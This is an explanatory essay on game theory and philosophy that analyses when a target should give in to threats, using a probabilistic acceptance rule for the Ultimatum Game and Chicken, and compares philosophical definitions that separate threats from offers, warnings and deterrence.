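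However, this difficulty is more a problem with how Yudkowsky and Soares state their theory than with refusing. Schwarz asks why they don't have the agent suppose something simpler: "I am the kind of agent who refuses in this situation." That supposition could be true or false, and it leads to the same answer in Mechanical Blackmail, because the story specifies how the threatener responds to each kind of agent. The lack of a method for drawing the graph becomes serious when the threatener's responses aren't specified.

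Even with the simpler supposition, most of the value of refusing comes from situations in which no letter is sent, so there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz finds it crazy to judge an act by what happens in situations where nobody performs it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the conclusion looks odd, but reply that deciding well means considering everything that depends on the decision, including whether the letter was sent.

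### A dispute about the word "rational"?

The two sides agree on the calculations, so they may disagree only about what to call them. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes that defenders of FDT describe refusal as cooperation with one's past self, who would have wanted to commit to refusing, rather than as the rational choice. The advice would be the same, and people who now find it absurd might accept it. A commenter on the post's LessWrong page thought this gave up the more important question, because it concedes, before ruling out a better account of rationality, that we should force our future selves to be irrational.

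Changing the word would remove some of the disagreement. Parfit could accept that the man on the island was loyal to a sensible plan, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that his last act was bad for him. But a different word would not help a target who has promised nothing, isn't especially proud, and has 24 hours to respond to the letter. CDT agents pay and FDT agents refuse. To choose between them, the target has to decide whether how the letter came to be sent should affect what they do now. Schwarz finds it obvious that it shouldn't, Yudkowsky and Soares build their theory on the view that it should, and neither side has an argument that persuades the other.

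## Giving in with a limited probability

A target can also choose a policy between always giving in and always refusing. Yudkowsky described one in *planecrash*, a work of online fiction in which children learn it as a way of dividing sweets. They sometimes accept an unfair offer, but rarely enough that the proposer would have done better to make a fair one. In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended the strategy to threats in general.

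### Twelve jellychips

The children play the Ultimatum Game with twelve "jellychips" and regard six each as fair. If a proposer asks to keep seven and offers five, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than six jellychips (7 × 6/7), so she gains nothing by asking for the seventh. If she asks to keep eight, the responder accepts with a probability below 6/8 by a slightly larger margin, so she expects even less.

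The teachers insist that this isn't retaliation. A proposer who keeps seven may honestly think seven is fair, so the responder lowers her expected gain only enough to remove the benefit of exaggerating.

*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) had already suggested the rule for dividing $10. If the responder accepts an offer of $4 with 83% probability, the proposer gets $4.98 on average and the responder gets $3.32. A responder who never accepts less than $5 would get nothing from the same offer.

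Yudkowsky described an earlier version, without random refusals, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two agents play four rounds of a game and get 12 each if they always cooperate, or 8 each if they never do. An agent who thinks 12 each is fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other agent 14, because otherwise nobody will offer it anything better. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other agent, because the other agent would have done better with the fair deal. The principle is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than theirs. When no such deal is available, random refusals have the same effect, because they lower both sides' average payoff.

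This wastes something, but probably no rule could avoid it. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Stuart Armstrong had proved that a bargaining rule can't both avoid waste and give agents no reason to lie about what they want. Commenters on the 2013 post discussed a version with no penalty, in which an agent who makes an unfair demand gets, on average, exactly what the other side considers fair for it. Such an agent does equally well whether it is fair or not, and may be unfair out of spite or by accident. The responder therefore accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7.

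### The bound

Against a target who gives in with probability *p*, a committed threat earns *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. The threatener does better to make no threat and get *b* if

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* < *b*.

Moving the terms without *p* to the right gives *p*(*g* + *c*) < *b* + *c*, and therefore

*p* < (*b* + *c*)/(*g* + *c*).

When *b* is above zero, we have to measure all three quantities from the same starting point. In the Ultimatum Game, that point is going home with nothing, and in Chicken it is the outcome where both drivers swerve. A successful threat then leaves the threatener *g* − *b* better off than if she had not made it, and a refused threat leaves her *b* + *c* worse off. The bound keeps the chance of success too low for the gain to make up for the loss.

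The formula gives the following limits for the games introduced so far:

| Game | *g* | *c* | *b* | *p* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game, $4 of $10 offered | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Ultimatum Game, $1 of $10 offered | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5/9, or 56% |
| Chicken, other driver committed | 5 | 100 | 2 | 102/105, or 97% |
| Alice's button | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 1/3, or 33% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000/1,001, or 99.9% |

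The first two limits match Yudkowsky's rule, and the third matches Samin's figure for Chicken. If the target swerves 97% of the time, a driver who commits to holding course expects a payoff of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 she would have got by agreeing to toss a coin.

In pure extortion, where *b* is zero, the limit is *c*/(*g* + *c*), so it depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat relative to what she demands. A blackmailer who would ruin herself along with her victim can't expect to profit from the threat even if the victim nearly always pays. If she would lose nothing by carrying it out, the limit is zero and the target must always refuse. This assumes that the target knows *c*.

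Sometimes making a threat costs money. If it costs *k*, whatever the target does, the numerator becomes *b* + *c* + *k*, so a target can occasionally give in even when *c* is zero. Ransomware works roughly like this, since criminals lose little by leaving a company's files locked but had to pay for the attack. In the model in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), attacks stop being profitable only when the probability of payment falls from its starting value of 56% to between 2.5% and 4.6%, depending on the average payment.

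### Why not refuse every time?

A target who always refuses is safely below any of these limits. The advantage of giving in sometimes appears when a threat arrives anyway.

In Chicken, a driver who never swerves for a committed opponent crashes every time he meets one and gets −100. A driver who swerves 97% of the time crashes in about 3% of these meetings and averages 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × (−100), or −3.97. Always swerving would get him −1, so he gives up about 3 points on average to avoid rewarding the threat.

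Schelling found the same bound from the other side. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960, asks how large a threat has to be to deter someone. In his example, an opponent gets 0 by behaving well, 1 by misbehaving and escaping punishment, and −*X* by misbehaving and being punished. A threat to punish with probability π makes misbehaving worth (1 − π) − π*X* on average. This is below zero once

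π > 1/(1 + *X*).

Here the misbehaviour is making a threat, and the punishment is the target's refusal. The threatener gains *g* − *b* if she succeeds and loses *b* + *c* if she doesn't, so *X* is (*b* + *c*)/(*g* − *b*). In Chicken that is 102/3, or 34, so the target must refuse with a probability above 1/35, or 2.9%, which is equivalent to the 97% limit on giving in.

Schelling also explains why the punisher should stay close to the minimum. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so its size doesn't matter, but threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size. The opponent may not have heard the threat, may already have committed himself, or may want things the punisher didn't expect. The punisher then has to follow through on a threat that hurts them both, and is better off having threatened only a small chance of punishment.

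His argument applies to the driver. Suppose some of the drivers he meets hold course whatever his policy is, and the rest toss a coin if his policy makes threatening unprofitable. Never swerving gets him −100 from the first group and 2 from the second, so it beats always swerving, which gets him −1, only if the first group is smaller than 1 in 34, or about 3% of drivers. Swerving 97% of the time beats always swerving as long as the first group is less than about half of all drivers.

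Mechanical Blackmail shows an even larger difference. At an error rate of 0.09%, always refusing cost the target $900 on average and always paying cost $1,000. If he instead pays 99% of the time, the blackmailer loses an average of $9,010 per threat (0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$9,010), so she still does better by not threatening him. If she threatens him by mistake, he loses $10,990 on average instead of $1,000,000. At the same error rate, his policy costs him about $10 on average.

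Bob has much less to gain, because pressing the button costs Alice only half of what she demands. If he pays 30% of the time, just under his limit, an unexpected threat costs him $7,300 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses.

These figures are based on the assumption that threateners make no more mistakes about a target who sometimes gives in than about one who never does, which is optimistic near the limit. In Chicken, threatening a driver who swerves 97% of the time leaves the threatener only 0.15 worse off than tossing the coin, whereas threatening one who never swerves leaves her 102 worse off. A slight misjudgement, or a little pleasure in winning, could outweigh a loss of 0.15. The target can make himself safer by refusing more often. If he swerves 95% of the time, threatening him leaves her 2.25 worse off, but his own average against a committed driver falls from −3.97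 to −5.95.

### Accepting in proportion to the offer

A simpler rule for the Ultimatum Game is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered, so the responder accepts $4 of $10 with 40% probability. This rule also makes an even split the proposer's best offer. The table compares it with Yudkowsky's rule, with each acceptance probability rounded down to a whole percentage.

| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule: accept | Proposer / responder expect | Share rule: accept | Proposer / responder expect |
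|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 / $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 / $2.50 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 / $3.32 | 40% | $2.40 / $1.60 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 / $2.13 | 30% | $2.10 / $0.90 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 / $1.24 | 20% | $1.60 / $0.40 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 / $0.55 | 10% | $0.90 / $0.10 |

The share rule wastes half the money even when the proposer makes a fair offer. Always accepting $5 or more would fix this, but the responder would still reject far more low offers than he needs to. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to other threats. When someone demands $1,000 and threatens to destroy $10,000, there is no "share offered", but the bound can still be calculated from the threatener's three payoffs alone.

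An advantage of the share rule is that it gives the proposer a clearer reason to be fair. Offering $3 instead of $5 lowers her expected payoff from $2.50 to $2.10 under the share rule, but only from $5 to $4.97 under Yudkowsky's rule.

### Rolling the die in practice

The target must roll a die that the threatener can't predict. If the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail could foresee the roll, she would start her program only when it was going to come up "pay", and the target's 1% chance of refusing would not deter her.

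He also has to follow the result of the roll. When it comes up "refuse", he is in the same position as the man with the coconut, and a CDT agent would ignore the roll and pay. Samin intends the strategy for agents who follow logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes FDT. Other agents need a commitment device. So randomizing doesn't settle the dispute between Schwarz and the defenders of FDT, though it makes the disputed case much rarer.

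The threatener also has to know roughly what *p* is. A policy of never paying is easy to check, since a single payment disproves it. Telling a target who pays 30% of the time from one who pays 50% takes a long record of past cases, and Alice would threaten only the second.

If she can't tell targets apart at all, her decision depends on the average *p* of everyone she might threaten. *Ultimatum Game* gives an example. If you accept offers of $3 with a probability of 70%, a proposer who offers you $3 expects $4.90 and would do better to offer $5. But some responders may be "doves" who accept $3 with a probability of 90%, from whom she expects $6.30. If more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove, she does better by offering $3 to everybody. The other responders can prevent this only by refusing more often than they would need to if there were no doves. Yudkowsky thinks this may be why people in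 experiments reject low offers more often than his rule would. Human proposers lose around 80 cents of expected gain for each dollar they take off the offer, compared with a cent or two in the table above.

In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the head of risk analytics at a financial technology company describes trying the idea at work. Before his annual review, he told his boss how likely he was to stay, depending on the result: 100% if he got the top rating, 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

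This shows that a manager used to thinking about risk will tolerate such a list, but it doesn't show that the list improved the rating. The employee had offered a cryptographic way of proving the roll was fair, but his boss thought that unnecessary and never saw the roll. An employee who always meant to stay could have published the same list. One commenter warned that in most workplaces the real employee would get a reputation for playing nasty games when he didn't get his way.

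Another commenter doubted that the die adds anything to a plain announcement that you will reject any offer below half. The commenter argued that the die gives a calculating proposer no reason to offer more, and that an optimistic one might make a low offer in the hope of a lucky roll. This is right about the proposer's incentives, but the die gives the responder a chance of getting something after a low offer, when a firm minimum would leave him with nothing.

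The same commenter asked why a responder who can publish a curve should stop at half. He could accept with a probability equal to the square of his share. A proposer who gave in to this would offer two-thirds of the money, since that maximises her own average. But the responder would accept only 4/9 of the time and average $2.96, less than the $5 from an even split. Greedier curves can earn him more against a proposer who always gives in. A proposer who follows Yudkowsky's rule, however, treats the curve as a demand and makes the generous offer only with a limited probability, so that the responder averages less than $5.

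### Repeated offers

The calculation for the Ultimatum Game assumes that a refusal ends the negotiation, but in most real bargaining the proposer can make another offer.

Suppose the responder applies Yudkowsky's rule to each offer separately. A proposer with $10 to divide can open by offering $1, which the responder accepts with probability just under 5/9. Each time he refuses, she raises the offer by $1, up to the fair split of $5, which he always accepts. On average, she gets about $8.33 and he gets about $1.67.

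He might decide to roll the die only once and refuse any later offer below $5. This is better, but she can still exploit it. If he accepts her opening offer of 9:1 half the time and they otherwise settle at 5:5, she averages (9 + 5)/2, or $7, and he averages $3.

The problem comes from setting *c* at zero in the bound, which assumes that a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. If she can fall back on an even split, she gets $5 after a refusal, so *c* is −5. The limit for the 9:1 offer then becomes (5 − 5)/(9 − 5), which is zero. A responder who is willing to take $5 afterwards therefore has to refuse every opening offer of $1.

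Samin's reply fits this result. It suggests two ways to deal with a proposer who improves her offers when they are rejected. In the first, the responder always rejects an offer made before the strategy has been explained, then tells her that an unfair next offer will be decided by a die roll, with no further offers if the roll goes against her. In the second, the responder rejects her early offers and makes self-favoring counteroffers until she stops improving hers, then rolls the die only on her best offer. Either way, the responder rolls the die only when a refusal would end the talks.

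Yudkowsky mentioned a similar problem in the 2013 post. Suppose a seller responds to an unfairly low price by selling half as many paperclips as the buyer wanted. This doesn't penalize the buyer if they can get the other half from another seller on the same terms. The penalty depends on where the other side ends up after trying all its alternatives.

The drawback of Samin's reply is that proposers sometimes have good reasons to come back. A buyer whose offer you rejected may try her next-best option, find it worse than she expected and return with a higher offer. Either side may also learn that the goods are worth more than they thought. A responder who commits to never reopening talks loses these deals, but one who reopens them whenever the proposer claims to have learned something new gives her a reason to start low and make that claim every time.

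The responder could allow for this if he knew how often proposers return. If a refused proposer comes back and settles at $5 half the time, she averages $2.50 after a refusal, and the limit for a 9:1 offer falls from 56% to (5 − 2.5)/(9 − 2.5), or 38%. But once proposers know that he reopens talks, more of them will plan to come back, and the limit falls towards zero. Nobody has proposed a rule that reopens talks for proposers with new information without also reopening them for proposers who only pretend to have it. Outside evidence, such as a published market price that has moved since the first offer, would help in some cases.

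### What *b* takes for granted

One attraction of the bound is that the target doesn't have to decide whether a demand is a threat. Take a responder who refuses anything below $5, who caused trouble for the naive rule. He is demanding exactly his fair share, so *g* and *b* are both 5, the limit on *p* is 1, and the proposer can give in every time. If he insists on $9, his *g* is 9, and the proposer should agree with a probability of less than 5/9. (Samin would apply the same limit to a stone with "Threat" written on it, which can't respond to anyone's policy.)

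But the target has to supply *b* by judging what the other side would get if everyone behaved fairly. In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which puts the idea into mathematical form, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The 2016 article suggests the Shapley value, a standard formula that divides a gain according to what each party contributes to it, but adds that nobody has derived the whole solution from a theory of rational choice.

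The payoffs alone don't determine what counts as "equal gains", because doubling all the numbers that represent an agent's preferences leaves those preferences unchanged. Someone must first decide how to compare one party's gains with the other's. This problem is easy to miss when the parties are dividing money, because an even split seems obvious.

The effect of *b* depends on the size of the other payoffs. In Chicken, a crash is so bad that lowering *b* from 2 to 0 only moves the limit from 97% to 95%. The Ultimatum Game has no outcome that bad, so *b* matters more. If a responder thinks the proposer deserves $4 instead of $5, the limit on his probability of accepting $1 falls from 56% to 44%.

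A target who is tempted to understate what the other side deserves would lose deals by doing so. Suppose each player sincerely believes that $6 of the $10 is their own fair share. The proposer keeps $6 and offers $4. The responder thinks she should have kept only $4, so he accepts with a probability of just under 4/6. They fail to agree about a third of the time and lose an average of $3.33 between them. If each player refused anything less than $6, they would never agree.

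## Which demands count as threats

Unlike a target who uses the limit on *p*, someone who follows the ordinary advice not to give in to threats needs a definition of a threat. These six demands are a good test of one:

- A lender will repossess a house unless the owner, who is behind on her mortgage, pays.
- A landlord will let a flat to someone else unless the tenant matches that person's offer.
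- A robber will shoot a householder unless he hands over his money.
- A state will jail people who evade tax or commit other crimes.
- A union will strike unless the employer raises pay.
- A bystander will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if the child's father, who can't swim, pays him $1,000.

Most people would want the definition to include the robber and leave out the lender and the landlord. They disagree about the others.

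### An act that hurts both sides

Game theory textbooks usually define a threat as a demand backed by an act that would leave both parties worse off than if the threatener ignored a refusal. The target has a reason to comply because the act would hurt him. If the act would benefit the threatener, the target should expect it anyway, so by mentioning it she gives him useful information rather than threatening him.

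By this definition, neither the lender nor the landlord makes a threat. Selling the house is better for the lender than letting the debt go unpaid, and the landlord has another tenant waiting. This is a good result, because anyone who ignored such demands on principle would soon lose their home.

A union that says it will strike unless its demands are met is making a threat, because in a strike the workers would lose wages and the employer would lose output. The state is also making a threat when it demands taxes, if catching and jailing an evader costs more than it recovers.

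The robber's case is less straightforward. Most robbers would rather not shoot, because the police work harder on a murder than on a robbery. But suppose the householder has seen her face. If he refuses, she expects to spend an average of four years in prison if she leaves and three if she shoots him. If he cooperates, she can tie him up and get away, so she has no need to shoot. Since she prefers shooting to backing down if he refuses, by the textbook definition she is stating a fact rather than making a threat.

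Under this definition, the bystander's demand is a threat if he would hate to watch the child drown, but not if he doesn't care about the child, because then he loses nothing by walking away. This result is also odd, because it puts the more decent man in the same class as the robber.

### The cost compared with never having threatened

The execution cost *c* compares carrying out the threat with never having made it, rather than with backing down. If the robber had never gone to the house, she would not be facing prison. Shooting the householder therefore leaves her worse off by three years in prison, so her demand counts as a threat.

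It is hard to decide what "never having made it" includes. Suppose the homeowner owes $200,000 and the lender can sell the house for $150,000. Repossessing leaves the lender $50,000 worse off than if it had never made the loan, so by that comparison every lender would be making a threat once house prices fell far enough. But repossessing leaves the lender $150,000 better off than if it had made the same loan without a right to repossess.

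The second comparison seems right because it removes only the threat. But if we remove only the robber's threat, she is still in the house and the householder has still seen her. Shooting him is then better for her than having made no demand, so the comparison again implies that she isn't making a threat. The payoffs don't determine how far back the comparison should start. The two cases differ in why each party got into its position. The robber broke in to make her demand, whereas the lender made a loan that the homeowner wanted.

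### Acting only to change the target's behaviour

This suggests a clause about purpose, that the threatener arranges to inflict the harm only because she expects this to change what the target does. The test is what she would do if she were sure that nothing would change the target's behaviour. The robber would stay at home, but the lender would still want the right to repossess, because it recovers $150,000 even from an owner who can't be persuaded to pay.

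The philosopher Robert Nozick worked on a similar clause in his 1969 essay "Coercion", and the lecture notes *Coercion* (2026) follow his reasoning. Nozick requires that part of the threatener's reason for deciding to inflict the harm is that it makes refusing worse for the target. Requiring that the threatener want the target to comply would be too strict, because a robber might have bet a friend that you will refuse, and hope that you do, while still intending to shoot you if you keep your money.

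This is also how he separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces before a union vote that he will close the business if the union wins. The notes distinguish four versions:

- He would rather stay open, but commits himself to closing in order to influence the vote. This is a threat.
- He doesn't care whether he closes, and announces it to influence the vote. This is also a threat.
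- He would rather close if the union wins, and says so in order to influence the vote. This is disputed.
- He would rather close, and says so purely to inform the workers. This is a warning.

In a disputed case, a teacher tells a lazy student that he will fail, hoping to make him work. Nozick considers this a warning rather than a threat because the student would fail even if the teacher said nothing, and the teacher has not decided to fail him in order to scare him.

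Schiller draws the line in a similar place. Someone who shouts that a rope bridge will break if you step on it is correcting your beliefs about the situation, while a threatener is trying to change the situation. People exploit the resemblance by presenting threats as warnings. In one of Schiller's examples, a parent who doesn't want to go to the cinema tells a child that there may be no time for ice cream if they go. Whether this meets the purpose clause depends on the parent's reasons, which the child can't see.

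Mixed motives also make it hard to say which punishments are threats. Jailing a violent criminal protects the public even if it deters nobody, while jailing a tax evader is mostly pointless unless it makes other people pay their taxes. If a threatened harm must be *only* to change behaviour, jailing the tax evader counts as a threat but jailing the violent criminal doesn't. Both count if, as Nozick has it, influencing behaviour need only be part of the reason.

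The table applies each clause separately. The last two columns assume that the robber has not yet broken in but the lender has already made the loan.

| Case | Hurts both sides | Costs more than never threatening | Only to change behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | no | no | no |
| Landlord with another tenant | no | no | no |
| Robber who would rather not shoot | yes | yes | yes |
| Robber who would shoot a witness | no | yes | yes |
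| Jail for tax evasion | yes | yes | yes |
| Jail for a violent criminal | no | no | no |
| Employer who doesn't care if he closes | no | no | yes |
| Strike | yes | yes | yes |
| Bystander who would otherwise help | yes | yes | yes |
| Bystander who would otherwise walk past | no | no | no |

Together the clauses classify the robber's and the lender's demands correctly. But they also count the demands of unions and tax collectors as threats, and not those of a man who would let a child drown. Many people would object to both results, usually because they think the definition measures harm from the wrong starting point.

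### Harm compared with what?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any offer has the same logical form as a threat. A salesman will give you a holiday only if you pay, and a robber will leave you unharmed only if you pay. Even "your money or your life" could come from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell threats from offers, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. The robber makes a threat because being shot is worse than an ordinary walk home, while the salesman makes an offer because going without the holiday is normal.

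Nozick's baseline for telling threats from offers was the normal or expected course of events, and "expected" has two meanings. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* calls them the statistical baseline, which is what usually happens, and the moral baseline, which is what ought to happen. Suppose a bystander will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if the child's father meets a demand. On the statistical baseline, this is a threat if people in the area usually rescue drowning children, because a refusal would leave the father worse off than he could expect. If they usually walk past, it is an offer. On the moral baseline, it is a threat wherever the pond is, assuming that anyone who can easily save a child ought to.

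Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. Compared with what normally happens, this is an offer, but hardly anyone would call it one. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which he isn't beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

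The same rule has a strange effect when the expected course of events shouldn't happen. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now also wants him to do a disagreeable task. Morally, the supplier should sell him nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick calls the new terms a threat. The lecture notes on Nozick object that a baker who raises the price of bread after a year may be making a bad offer, but surely not a threat.

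Michael Gorr suggested that if preferences matter when the baselines differ, they should always matter. But on that view, a power company that cuts off customers for not paying would be making coercive threats, because most people would prefer free electricity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr accepts something similar for private habits: if Jones hates Smith watching television, Smith's proposal to stop for a fee is coercive.

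Harry Frankfurt instead asked how the recipient would fare without the proposer's contribution. A later handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), calls this the "subtraction baseline". Without the baker there would be no bread, so a higher price is still an offer. Without the slave owner there would be no beatings, so his proposal is a threat. Without the callous bystander the child would still drown, so his demand is an offer, however disgraceful.

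David Zimmerman's island example shows why it matters what we imagine removing from a situation when we judge whether a proposal is a threat. An employer offers a destitute islander a job at starvation wages. If the employer vanished, she would have no job. But the employer has also been stopping anyone from building boats, and without that interference she could have left for a better job on the mainland. Zimmerman therefore calls the offer coercive. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* suggests that blocking the boats is the coercive act, rather than offering the job, which seems a clearer description.

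All these baselines refer to an outcome that is no longer available. Once Alice has made her threat, Bob can lose $1,000 or $10,000, but he can't choose to be left alone. The father by the pond also has to choose between $1,000 and something much worse. If we looked only at the options left to them, we couldn't tell a threat from a trade, and every neighbour who refrained from blowing up your car would count as doing you a favour. One sceptical conclusion is that "threat" is just our name for proposals we do better not to cooperate with. The advice to refuse threats would then give almost no guidance, since we would have to know which proposals to refuse before we could call them threats.

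A better answer starts from what the target wants other people to do, which is for traders to choose them and threateners to choose somebody else. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the related point that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, while successful bargaining doesn't encourage anyone to harm you. This test handles the main cases well, since the father is glad that the callous bystander came along and the householder is not glad that the robber did. It is less helpful when the same person does something useful and something harmful at once, like an employer who provides the only work on the island and is also the reason nobody can leave.

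### The Baron and the Countess

Stuart Armstrong tested the definition on deliberately absurd stories, using characters from *The Blackmail Equation*, which sets out a model of Yudkowsky's. The Countess of Rectitude is having an affair with Baron Chastity, and a blackmailer threatens to reveal it. The blackmailer may be the Baron himself, even though exposure would devastate him too.

In the later stories, the Baron keeps finding new ways to profit from the Countess. He leaves their love letters with an acolyte and orders him to publish them unless she hands over a precious vase. This is plainly blackmail, but it fails because a servant has already broken the vase, so the Countess can't comply and the acolyte publishes the letters.

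The Countess then acquires one of the god Hermes's winged sandals, which is almost worthless without the other. The Baron remembers seeing the other one in a shop and hurries to buy it to sell to her at a high price. He finds that he already owns it and has ordered his staff to give it to charity, so he cancels the donation. When a puppy chews up the sandal, he pays the god Hephaestus to make another, which leaves Hephaestus too busy to make one for her. The Baron is now 19.98 silver pieces out of pocket. He vows to accept no less than 20 and tells the acolyte to kill his prize kangaroo if he accepts less. On his way to see her, he considers giving her the sandal as a present but decides against it.

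Armstrong asks after each step whether this is still blackmail. The Baron buys a sandal he has no use for, everything he does makes sense only if it gets money out of the Countess, and she would rather he didn't do it. This fits the definition of blackmail, but dealers also make their living by buying things because they know who will want them.

The baselines separate some of the steps. Without the Baron's involvement, the Countess could have bought the sandal herself or commissioned one from Hephaestus, so blocking those two options leaves her worse off in the same way as the employer's ban on boats. Deciding against a present takes nothing from her that she had reason to expect. The vow is a problem because it is a threat by all three clauses and also an ordinary reserve price. The Baron has already spent his money, so he would gain by selling at 19.99, and refusing that price would hurt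 them both. He makes the vow only to get more out of the Countess.

Armstrong gives a less fanciful case in *Semi open thread blackmail*. A maker agrees to build a car for a buyer for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour, which didn't seem worth specifying because the buyer much prefers black, and black paint costs £1 while green costs £150. The maker then demands an extra £50 not to paint the car green. Green paint would cost him £149 more than black, so his only reason to use it is to put pressure on the buyer. The buyer might still prefer a green car for £100 to no deal at all, so he is worse off only compared with the black car they had both expected. The statistical baseline gives the right answer here because the two parties shared that expectation, but strangers meeting for the first time may not have one.

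### Refusers make threats too

The definition also covers people who are trying to resist threats. Refusing a low offer in the Ultimatum Game costs both players money, and the responder can gain from a policy of refusing only if it induces better offers, so the policy meets all three clauses. Yudkowsky's gentler rule also meets them, because the responder rolls the die only to get proposers to offer $5.

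Even "I refuse all threats" is a threat by this definition. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing after the letter arrives ruins both sides, and the target adopts the policy only so that the threatener will leave him alone.

Retaliation is an even clearer case. If Bob warns Alice that he will press his own button after she presses hers, he is promising to pay $1,000 for something that won't bring his money back. Ellsberg saw no difference in structure between blackmail and deterrence, because both are coercion, the use of threats to influence someone's choice. But if Alice, like Bob, has a rule of never giving in to threats, she ought to ignore his. She presses her button, he presses his, and following the same rule leaves Bob $11,000 poorer and Alice $2,500 poorer.

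### Separating deterrence from extortion

Anyone who wants to refuse extortion and still practise deterrence needs a way to tell them apart. It isn't enough to say that deterrence asks the other side to leave things as they are, as when Bob wants Alice not to touch her button, while extortion asks them to hand something over, as when Alice wants Bob's money. Almost any demand can be described either way. A robber wants the householder to hand over his money or, equally, to refrain from keeping it. The two sides may also be in dispute over the status quo itself. A slave owner could say that he is only asking for the plantation to carry on as usual. When a union's contract expires and the employer offers the old wage, either side can accuse the other of changing the status quo.

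A more popular approach uses rights. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the standard account, calls a proposal a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be. This gives attractive answers for most of the list. The robber's demand is a threat, but the others are not, because the homeowner agreed to the mortgage, citizens owe their taxes, and workers may withdraw their labour. It also explains why the same $50 can be a price or a bribe. A private pharmacist may charge it for a medicine, but a public one who is supposed to dispense the medicine free may not.

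Blackmail in the everyday sense is a problem for this approach. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) uses the example of someone who demands money from a celebrity to keep quiet about her adultery. People may lawfully sell true information, so the blackmailer threatens only to do what he has a right to do, yet nearly everyone thinks his demand should be a crime. The paper treats this as a conflict between intuition and reflection. Kiener describes a fix that some theorists have adopted, which is to count a lawful act as illegitimate when the threatener connects it to the demand in an undue way, like threatening to report someone's crimes unless they join a clinical trial. But "undue" then needs a definition that excludes strikes, which also use a lawful act to get something else.

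Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* gives another reason to doubt that the wrong of a threat comes entirely from the threatened act. A convincing bluff that you will hurt someone is likely to be worse than a false warning about some other danger, and wrong in a different way, even though you don't intend to hurt anyone in either case.

For a target choosing a policy, the larger problem with relying on rights is that the incentives don't depend on who is right. If you pay a threatener who sincerely believes you owe her the money, she will come back, just as a cynical one will. The two sides also often disagree about who owes what. When firefighters strike, the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering the public. If both classify their own threats as deterrence and the other's as extortion, both will stand firm. Kiener also notes that theorists who define coercion without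 moral terms count a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercive, just like a robber's demand. That sensibly describes what the gunman faces, even if he has no right to hold a gun.

A threat could be defined by fairness instead of rights, as a demand for more than the person making it would get from the best outcome that rational agents could coordinate on. A responder who insists on $9 of $10 would then be making a threat, but one who insists on $5 wouldn't. This definition preserves Yudkowsky's rule but makes the classification very sensitive to small changes. If the responder contributed slightly less than he thought, his demand for $5 becomes a threat.

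Judging a demand by its fairness still requires a baseline. Suppose a highwayman stops a merchant carrying $1,000 of silk and can burn it all. If they have to agree on a division or lose the silk, this looks like the Ultimatum Game, and an even split looks fair. But a merchant who splits evenly with four highwaymen in a row has $62.50 left. The Shapley value, which Yudkowsky suggested as a measure of fairness, depends on what each party could get without the other. If "without the highwayman" means that he refuses to cooperate and burns the silk, the merchant alone gets nothing, and the formula gives them $500 each. If it means that he isn't there, the merchant alone gets $1,000, and the highwayman's fair share is zero. The second reading is surely right, but the formula doesn't specify which one to use.

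### Threateners who change what they want

The purpose clause lets threateners avoid the definition by changing what they want. Suppose Alice has her brain altered so that pressing the button after a refusal gives her pleasure worth $600 to her. Pressing it costs $500, so she now gains $100, and *c* is −$100. She would press it for the pleasure, whether or not this influenced anybody, so she is no longer making a threat under any of the clauses so far. She can honestly tell Bob that she is only informing him of what she will want to do, but he still loses $10,000.

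A further clause closes this gap. If someone made themselves want to carry out the harm in order to influence targets, we judge the demand by their earlier preferences. Before the operation, Alice would have lost $500 by pressing the button, so her demand is still a threat.

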